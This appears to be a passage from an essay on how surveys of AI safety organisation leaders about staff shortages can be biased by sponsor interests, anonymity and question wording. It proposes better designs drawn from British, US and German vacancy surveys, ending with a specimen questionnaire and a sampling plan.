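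The first step in distinguishing real capacity from inflated answers would be to get each organisation's current budget. A request for $5 million is modest for an organisation that spends $20 million a year but extraordinary for one that spends $1 million. Leaders with real capacity should be able to list what they would buy and should be asking actual funders for similar amounts. If they got the money, they would spend most of it within the year on projects nearly as good as their existing ones. Leaders who had inflated their answers would be more likely to end the year with unspent reserves or much weaker projects.

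### Advisers, trainers and funders

The organisations that run the surveys can also benefit from a reported shortage. 80,000 Hours offered readers of its 2017 and 2018 results individual advice about working at the surveyed organisations, and pointed them to vacancies on its job board. It told unsure readers that there was "huge value in finding out whether you might be a good fit". A more serious shortage makes its advice and job board appear more useful.

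Three of the respondents each year were its own staff. Another three came from CEA in 2017 and two in 2018, so the two organisations accounted for six of 38 respondents in 2017 and five of 37 in 2018. These people had as much right to answer as other leaders, but it would be easy to check whether the results change without them.

A sponsor can have convictions at stake as well as business interests. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' 2017 announcement, Jacy Reese noted that the survey's author and 80,000 Hours both strongly favoured movement-building and work on the far future. He thought the rule for choosing organisations conveniently suited those views. By his count, which the published list of organisations made possible, 26.5 of the 31 respondents he could classify worked in those two areas. The author replied that any definition leaves borderline cases, and that he had listed the organisations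 so that readers could judge for themselves.

Respondents may also repeat a sponsor's own opinions. 80,000 Hours observed that the high demand for operations staff in 2018 agreed with its article calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. If respondents had already read the article, their answers partly reflected it.

80,000 Hours' later publications are the best evidence that it acted in good faith and wasn't only trying to send employers as many applicants as possible. It warned job seekers in 2019 not to rely on the dollar values. It also said that the 20 or so organisations had only about 20 to 40 openings a year, fewer than a large consulting firm, and that nobody should plan a career around getting one.

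MATS has a more direct financial interest. In its late-2025 report, it wrote that fellowship programmes like its own play a crucial role as hiring pipelines. It ended the report by thanking three funders (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy) and inviting donations for its next programme. MATS disclosed these interests, as Linnik and Ismaili did their stake in generalist hiring. A disclosed interest is a reason to read a report carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted the findings.

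Several of the findings were inconvenient for MATS. Employers had doubts about three-month fellowships, labs tended to fill safety jobs from within, and organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. MATS also had little obvious reason to invent a shortage of senior supervisors, since its programme trains new researchers.

MATS's interests may have had more influence on its recommendations. It set out to learn how organisations like itself could prepare people better, and its recommendations included longer assessments, standard references from mentors and practice on large codebases. None concerned pay, although higher pay might bring in experienced people sooner. The choice of question can favour a sponsor even if the interviewer reports every answer faithfully.

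Funders also took part. Open Philanthropy staff made up five of the 38 respondents in 2017 and four of the 37 in 2018, and 80,000 Hours also consulted two major donors in 2017. Funders know a lot about staffing because they see the plans and budgets of many organisations. But a funder with more money than good projects will feel a shortage of people especially strongly, and can also cite the shortage as a respectable explanation for unspent money.

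These relationships were a particular problem for the 2018 question about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add certain people to the community. Some of the 18 who answered may have worked for Open Philanthropy, and others for organisations that could apply for grants to find such people. A high answer supported larger grants to recruiters, including 80,000 Hours. Comparing the recruiters' answers with the rest would show whether this incentive affected their answers, but 80,000 Hours didn't publish the answers by employer.

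### What anonymity gains and costs

Anonymity makes it easier for leaders to be frank. They can admit to having poor managers without alarming donors, or put a low value on a junior colleague without the colleague finding out. One respondent in 2017 wrote that raising salaries could make their organisation look worse to donors, which they might not have said under their own name.

Because responses are anonymous, outsiders can't compare what a leader said with the organisation's vacancies, salaries or later hiring. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 gave little weight to academic references, because every professor says their students are brilliant, but a lot to evaluations from AI safety researchers whose judgement they trusted. Recommendations are as easy to exaggerate as survey answers, but an employer can remember whose earlier recommendations turned out well, while anonymous respondents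 don't risk their reputations by exaggerating.

80,000 Hours anonymised the answers for outsiders but could see who gave each one. A leader hoping for referrals could still use their answers to impress the organisation best placed to supply them, and no outsider could contradict the claim. Hiding names from 80,000 Hours too would have weakened that incentive but made strange answers harder to follow up.

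Defenders of these surveys could reply that an individual leader gains very little from results published as averages. If the reported shortage attracts 37 good applicants and 37 employers compete for them on equal terms, each can expect to hire one. Exaggerating has almost no downside for a leader, but it also has almost no benefit unless the leader hopes for personal help from the surveyor.

A reader of the 2019 survey complained that the organisers had chosen an unsatisfying middle ground, with some appearance of transparency but much of the substance withheld. CEA replied that it understood the frustration, but that it had generally published nothing from earlier forums and had decided to release more that year. Anonymous results were an improvement if the alternative was to publish nothing.

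### British employers and the shortage list

Employers in other fields sometimes have much more to gain from a reported shortage. Since 2008 Britain's Migration Advisory Committee, an independent group of economists and migration experts, has advised the government on which occupations are short of workers. Employers could more easily hire from abroad for occupations on the official shortage list.

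According to *Review of the Shortage Occupation List* (Bell, Kiwan and colleagues, 2023), employers could pay migrants in a listed occupation 80% of its going rate, as long as the salary was at least £20,960, while the general minimum for other occupations was £26,200. For a job with a going rate of £22,000, a listing therefore lowered the minimum salary by £5,240 a year. Leaders of AI safety organisations could not expect such a clear reward for answering a survey.

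The Migration Advisory Committee has always used other evidence alongside employers' reports of shortages. Its *Assessing labour market shortages* (2017) describes employer surveys as valuable but limited to what employers choose to report, so the committee also looked at pay, hours, employment and vacancies. Employers with a real shortage should raise pay to attract staff, and because a pay rise costs money, it is harder to fake than a survey answer.

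In 2023 the Migration Advisory Committee reduced its main evidence to four charts for each occupation, showing changes in pay, changes in hours worked, the number of former workers who might return, and online vacancies per 100 employees (*Shortage Methodology review*, 2023). Employers could see the charts before they submitted evidence, and the committee asked them to explain where their experience differed, so an employer who claimed a severe shortage while pay was falling would have to say why.

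A shortage doesn't always lead to higher pay or longer hours, because public-sector pay responds slowly and hours stop rising once staff can't take on more overtime. Pay can also rise without a shortage when workers become more productive.

Employers and others sent in evidence on 145 occupations in 2023, and the committee recommended only eight for the national list. The other 137 claims may still have been true, because the committee also considered whether migration was a sensible remedy, worried about the exploitation of low-paid migrants, and excluded many occupations that a listing would hardly have helped.

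The latest review shows that such claims are hard to check even with national statistics. For the Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List* (2026), businesses and their representatives made 167 cases in 31 submissions, covering 64 of the 82 occupations under review. The committee recommended 28 occupations. Only seven failed for lack of evidence of a shortage, while 36 dropped out because no government department had submitted the required plan for making better use of British workers. The committee found the plans' evidence of shortage generally weak, but its own data were rarely conclusive either, so it gave borderline occupations the benefit of the doubt.

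The same checks would be harder to apply to AI safety. The committee discards figures based on fewer than 25 people, and a national survey would include very few people from a field of about 1,100. Pay is also a less reliable sign of a shortage there. Rising pay would support the leaders' reports, but charities may hold salaries down during a real shortage to avoid displeasing donors, so flat pay wouldn't refute those reports.

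### Telling sincere answers from strategic ones

There is little direct evidence that AI safety leaders overstate their shortages. 80,000 Hours named self-promotion as a possible bias but didn't estimate its size. The survey reports show that leaders had motives to exaggerate, but don't measure how much they exaggerated, if at all.

A high average score for talent constraint doesn't help, because honest and strategic leaders could both produce it. Other comparisons would be more useful:

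| Comparison | If leaders are sincere | If leaders are strategic | If leaders promote themselves unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a trainer and to a donor | Much the same | More need of people reported to the trainer, more need of money to the donor | Much the same |
| Needs the surveyor can and can't meet | Both reported | Mostly those it can meet | Both reported |
| Value of own staff and similar staff elsewhere | Similar | Own staff higher if that brings help or credit | Own staff higher |
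| Suitable applicants who need little supervision | Usually hired | Often rejected | Usually hired |

The published results allow rough versions of some of these comparisons, which suggest that leaders were mostly sincere about their needs. MATS's interviewees stressed a shortage of senior supervisors, whom its three-month fellowship can't produce. In 2018 only five respondents said their organisation would need more people who were extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism, and none named this as a need of the movement. 80,000 Hours found this interesting because the respondents worked to promote the movement's ideas and might have been expected to ask for more people who shared them.

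The leaders' answers to different audiences seem to give more reason to suspect them of answering strategically. They mostly told 80,000 Hours in 2017 and 2018 that they lacked people, but told an imaginary funder in 2024 that they had room for another $86.25 million. However, the questions were different, many of the respondents had probably changed, and donors had lost a great deal of money when FTX collapsed in 2022. An organisation can also need both staff and money.

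The values leaders placed on hires in 2018 are somewhat consistent with unintended self-promotion. At the median, leaders valued three years of work by a senior colleague at their own organization more highly than any permanent recruit who would work elsewhere, though those recruits may have been less senior.

Hiring behaviour is equally hard to interpret. Leaders who report a shortage strategically might turn away good applicants, but so might honest leaders who have nobody free to supervise a newcomer. Applicants who needed almost no supervision would be the most informative cases, but the surveys didn't record what happened to them.

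## Survey designs that would reduce these errors

Employers' hiring records would show what happened to applicants. Government statisticians already ask employers for such records, and several of their methods would work in a field of about 1,100 people. A surveyor would need more than one of these methods, because a complete list of employers would keep labs from being left out but wouldn't make confusing questions clearer.

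### Whom to ask

A published list of all known AI safety employers, sorted by type, would reduce coverage error. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics draws the sample for its monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) mainly from a register of employers with about 95% of the country's nonfarm payroll jobs. According to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, a new workplace takes about a year to appear on the register, so the bureau estimates the missing hiring from earlier years' patterns. AI safety is too young and changes too fast for such estimates, so whoever kept the list would have to update it before every survey.

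A public list of employers would let readers point out omissions, but it wouldn't settle what counts as AI safety. The surveyor could mark the disputed cases, such as university groups that study robustness, and publish the results with and without them.

Asking one person per employer would stop large groups of colleagues from dominating the results. In the UK's Employer Skills Survey, interviewers look for the person at each site with the most responsibility for staffing. According to *Employer Skills Survey 2022-2024* (2025), the survey covers sites instead of whole companies because skill problems are felt most acutely there. For a frontier lab, the equivalent unit would be a team that does its own hiring. One person can still be wrong about their own workplace, but second answers from a dozen employers would show how often colleagues disagree and provide the intraclass correlation, which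 nobody has published.

Weighting corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of employers. The British statisticians produce two sets of weights, one for estimating the share of sites and one for estimating the share of employees or vacancies. An AI safety survey would also need both. For advice to job seekers, planned hiring would be an even better weight than headcount, but employers can exaggerate their plans, whereas outsiders can roughly check headcount. One large lab could dominate the result with either of these weights, so the surveyor should also publish the unweighted figures.

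### Counting refusals

A response rate is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. For the 2024 British survey, interviewers started with 108,950 records and completed 22,712 interviews. The *Employer Skills Survey 2024 UK report* gives a response rate of 65%, but this counts only employers that interviewers reached and that gave a final answer. It excludes 36,472 records dropped after the agreed number of calls and 16,308 with unusable phone numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually divides responses by all units that are or might be eligible. By that method, the British rate would be about 21%.

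The Bureau also cautions that response rates are a poor guide to non-response bias. In Germany's job vacancy survey, only 10.4% of the workplaces contacted in 2022 responded. *The IAB Job Vacancy Survey* (Diegmann, Gürtzgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how statisticians use official records to compare the workplaces that answered with those that didn't by size, industry, average wage and average age of staff. They then give more weight to answers from the kinds of workplace that seldom respond.

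An AI safety surveyor could adjust for refusals using each employer's type, size, location and public vacancies. This works only if employers that match on these characteristics would give similar answers. If leaders refuse because they are too short of staff to spare the time, and none of these characteristics reveals the shortage, the bias remains. The surveyor could check for this by asking those who refuse for a single number, such as how many posts they have open, and comparing it with the respondents' answers.

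Calling employers repeatedly also helps. British interviewers called even the smallest sites at least eight times before giving up, and could call the largest up to 23 times. But some employers won't take part no matter how often they're called. In 2024 no bank would provide contact details for its branches, which limited what the statisticians could report about financial services in Scotland. A frontier lab could also refuse.

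### Two versions of a question

Randomly giving half the respondents one wording of a question and half the other would isolate the effect of the wording. The obstacle is the size of the field. The smallest difference that such an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

detectable difference = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ number of people in each group)

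If future answers vary about as much as those of 2018, the formula gives:

| Type of answer | 40 respondents | 60 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 4 | 1.0 point | 0.8 points |
| Share of respondents who tick a skill, if about half do | 44 percentage points | 36 percentage points |
| Dollar value of a senior hire | Factor of 4 | Factor of 3 |

The last row compares typical answers as ratios because a few huge answers would dominate a comparison of means. Tunçel and Hammitt found that people ask, on average, about 3.3 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. If leaders showed the same ratio for a hire, 60 respondents would probably be enough to detect it, while 40 would miss it about a third of the time. Neither sample size would be enough to reliably detect a wording that raised the value of a hire by half.

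Asking everyone both versions, in random order, would make the test much more sensitive. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, a survey of 40 people could detect a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4. But someone who has just written $1 million may pick a second figure that seems consistent with it, so the analyst should also compare the two versions using only each person's first answer.

An experiment like this can show that two wordings produce different answers, but not which answer is closer to the truth. It also doesn't correct for who is missing from the sample.

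### How official surveys define a vacancy

Surveys can most easily avoid hypothetical bias by asking about things that have already happened, rather than imagined scenarios such as a colleague's disappearance. Employers can look up how many posts are open, how long each has been open, how many people applied, how many refused an offer and whether the employer had to raise the pay.

"Open" still needs a definition. In JOLTS, which covers about 21,000 workplaces, a post is open on the last business day of the month if it meets three conditions:

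- a specific position exists and there is work for it
- the job could start within 30 days, whether or not the employer can find someone by then
- the employer is actively recruiting from outside the workplace

Word of mouth counts as active recruiting, which matters because many employers in the field hire through friends. Jobs open only to existing staff don't count. Excluding them suits a survey for outside applicants, but it leaves out the safety jobs that labs fill with their own engineers.

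The British survey adds two narrower categories: hard-to-fill vacancies, which the employer is struggling to fill, and skill-shortage vacancies, which are hard to fill because applicants lack the required skills, qualifications or experience. In 2024, employers had an estimated 938,800 vacancies, of which 37% were hard to fill and 27% were skill-shortage vacancies. More than a quarter of the hard-to-fill vacancies therefore had some other cause, whereas the leader surveys put all such cases under "talent".

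These definitions let the employer decide which skills to require. An organisation that requires ten years' experience in AI safety will have a skill-shortage vacancy until it relaxes that requirement. Asking employers for their written requirements and the number of applicants who met them would help readers judge whether candidates were scarce or the requirements were too strict.

### The last hire and the last failure

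In 2018, leaders valued a "typical" recent hire, and each could decide who that was. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which runs the German survey, asks about the last person hired in the past 12 months. If several people started on the same day, the employer picks the one whose surname comes first in the alphabet. IAB's *FAQ* acknowledges that this person may not be typical of that employer, but over thousands of workplaces the unusual hires average out. They would average out much less well over 60 workplaces, though employers still couldn't choose which hire to value.

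Employers then report how long the search took, how many people applied and what compromises they made. They separately answer questions about their last failed search and why they stopped it. These questions would be especially useful in AI safety, because surveys that ask about new employees or count open posts miss abandoned searches.

A count of current vacancies over-represents posts that take longer to fill. If an organisation opens equal numbers of senior and junior posts, and fills senior posts in 20 weeks and junior ones in ten, two-thirds of its open posts on a typical day will be senior. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 vacancies directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles and only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers.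 Part of that gap could arise because senior posts stay open longer. Anyone can repeat the count, which is an advantage over a private survey, but it covers only organisations with a public feed.

### Where records mislead

Employers can also hire many people without recording many vacancies. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) analysed JOLTS records from 2001 to 2006. Workplaces that reported no vacancies at the end of a month made 42% of all hires in the following month, partly because employers opened and filled posts between counts. A survey of AI safety employers should therefore ask about hires over a year as well as current vacancies.

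The opposite problem is harder to solve. An employer that expects to find nobody suitable may not open a post. Suppose two organisations each need three research managers. One advertises and fails to fill the posts, while the other hears about this and doesn't advertise. The records show three vacancies at the first and none at the second, although the shortage is the same. Employers with no one to supervise a newcomer may also leave posts unopened, so some of the worst bottlenecks would not appear in the records.

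The surveyor can ask about positions that an employer had money for but didn't open. This brings back some of the guesswork, since a leader can easily say they would have hired five more people. Asking whether the positions were in an approved budget would rule out some wishful answers.

Funders also can't judge from records whether a hire's work was worth the money, even if the records show that the employer searched for 30 weeks and raised the salary twice.

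### Forecasts that someone can score

Training takes time, so people who run programmes need to know what employers will want in a few years. MATS's late-2025 report included several forecasts. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors, who open up new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Neither forecast included a number, so people could easily disagree later about whether it had come true.

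When a reader asked in the comments how well MATS's 2024 report had held up, MATS had not formally assessed it. The reader found the new report convincing but noted that it would be bad if the jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared. The reply was that, judging by the past, the new predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change", and that it would be worth checking again in two years.

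That check will be difficult unless someone first decides what would count as a miss. MATS could turn its forecast about junior staff into a question with a date and a source: "What is the probability that your organisation will hire fewer junior technical staff in 2027 than in 2025?" A common way to mark the answers is the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A leader who gives a 70% chance that hiring will fall scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so a leader whose average score is higher than that would have done better with that approach.

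Leaders could also forecast how many people they will hire and give a range that they are 80% sure will contain the actual number. If 40 leaders judge their uncertainty well and their results are independent, about 32 of the ranges should be right, and anything from 27 to 37 would be unsurprising. But a funding crash or a much better AI model could make most of the ranges wrong at once, so one year would be a weak test of the leaders' judgement.

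Scoring leaders' hiring forecasts against the hires they make would address overconfidence and vagueness. It would also give leaders a reason not to exaggerate, if the surveyor can link the forecasts to their names. But it tests forecasts of hiring, not of need. A leader who expects five hires and makes two may have lacked candidates, money or managers, so the surveyor has to ask which in the follow-up.

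### Long interviews

Answers to some questions, such as what a hire is worth, can't be checked against records. For these questions, a surveyor could use long interviews, which 80,000 Hours considered in 2018, although the 2019 survey was again a questionnaire.

To test whether a leader's valuation is stable, an interviewer could ask what a recent hire is worth, then raise points the leader may have missed, such as the management time the hire uses and other uses for the money. The leader would answer again at the end of the interview, and once more two weeks later without any prompting. If the figure fell from $3 million to $600,000 and stayed there, the first answer was probably a hasty guess. If it changed every time, the leader doesn't have a settled value to report, and the surveyor should publish a range or nothing.

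A stable answer can still be wrong, because the leader may have a lasting bias in favour of their own staff or may have adopted the interviewer's opinion. Using two interviewers who raise the points in different orders would reveal some of the interviewers' influence.

The main expense is leaders' time. Two one-hour sessions with each of 60 leaders would take 120 hours. If an organisation values a tenth of a manager's working year at $100,000, as in 80,000 Hours' earlier example, an hour is worth about $500 and the interviews would cost $60,000. Interviewing 12 leaders would cost $12,000. Long interviews could also put off the leaders with the worst staff shortages. A better design would send a short questionnaire to everyone and invite a random dozen respondents to be interviewed.

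### What to publish

Better reporting would take very little effort. 80,000 Hours' 2025 newsletter ranks the training programmes that respondents recommended but gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether BlueDot's courses came first by one mention or 15. BlueDot says only that it spoke to "10+" hiring managers.

A report should state how many employers of each type were on the list, how many the surveyor contacted, how many refused and how many answered each question. It should include the exact wording and dates, and show the main results excluding responses from the sponsor's staff. The British statisticians publish their full questionnaire and normally don't report a figure based on fewer than 50 employers. Of the main leader surveys, only the 2026 Summit questionnaire had at least 50 respondents, so that rule would leave almost nothing to publish about AI safety. Reports on small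 groups can instead give counts, such as "six of nine university groups", which don't mislead at any sample size. Percentages are not much use for groups that small.

None of this removes a sponsor's interest in the result. An organisation that doesn't train or place staff could run the survey, or the sponsor could publish its planned analysis before seeing any answers.

### A specimen questionnaire

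The following eight items could go to every type of employer. Someone with access to the hiring records could complete the first five, leaving only three for the team's leader.

1. How many posts were open on 1 March? Count a post if the work and money exist, the job could start within 30 days and you are recruiting from outside. Give each post's title and main tasks.
2. For each open post, how many weeks have you been recruiting, how many people have applied, and how many met the written requirements?
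3. Who was the last person you hired from outside in the past 12 months? (Give the job, not the name. If several started on the same day, choose the first surname in the alphabet.) How long did the search take, how many people applied, and did you change the pay or requirements?
4. Why did your last unsuccessful search end? Choose the main reason: too few applicants, too few who met the requirements, no reliable way to choose between them, a refused offer, nobody to supervise, lack of money, a limit on headcount, or something else.
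5. In the past 12 months, how many job offers did you make, how many did people refuse, and for how many posts did you raise the pay to fill them?
6. How many posts were in your approved budget for the past 12 months but never opened, and why?
7. *Version A:* From 0 to 4, how much did a lack of talent hold back your work in the past 12 months? How much did a lack of money? *Version B:* From 0 to 4, how much did each of these hold back your work: a lack of suitable applicants, a lack of people to supervise them, a lack of money?
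8. How many people will you hire from outside in the next 12 months, by type of job? For each number, give a range that you are 80% sure will contain the true figure.

Item 7 tests whether "talent" scores are high partly because leaders have nowhere else to report a lack of managers. If so, the score for applicants in version B should be lower than the score for talent in version A. With 60 respondents, the surveyor could expect to detect a drop of about 0.8 points. The questionnaire leaves out the value of a hire because that question belongs in the long interviews.

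### A sampling plan for 150 employers

Suppose the public list contains 150 employers, counting each hiring team at a lab separately. This number and the breakdown below are only illustrative. The surveyor could invite all the labs, government bodies and larger organisations, and a random selection of the rest:

| Type | On the list | Invited | Answers | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
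| Hiring teams at frontier labs | 15 | 15 | 6 | 2.5 |
| University groups | 30 | 20 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Government bodies | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Other employers with 10 or more staff | 25 | 25 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Other employers with fewer than 10 staff | 70 | 30 | 18 | 3.9 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 60 | |

Each weight is the number of employers in a group on the list divided by the number in that group that answer, so the 18 small organisations that answer represent all 70. For results about jobs, the surveyor would also multiply each weight by headcount. Effort is better spent persuading a selected 100 employers to reply than collecting answers from whichever of the 150 are keenest to answer, even though emailing all 150 would be easy.

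Small employers could take part in two rounds and then sit out for a time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* similarly keeps most workplaces in its sample for 36 months, then leaves them out for at least three years. Surveying each employer twice would let the surveyor measure change within the same organisations, and rotating employers would spread the work of responding among them.

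If the employers that didn't answer resembled those of the same type that did, a result of 50% for all 150 employers would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The margin for the labs alone would be about 30 points, because only six of the 15 teams answered. The surveyor should describe those six answers individually, if the labs agree, and spend any spare time trying to reach the other nine teams.
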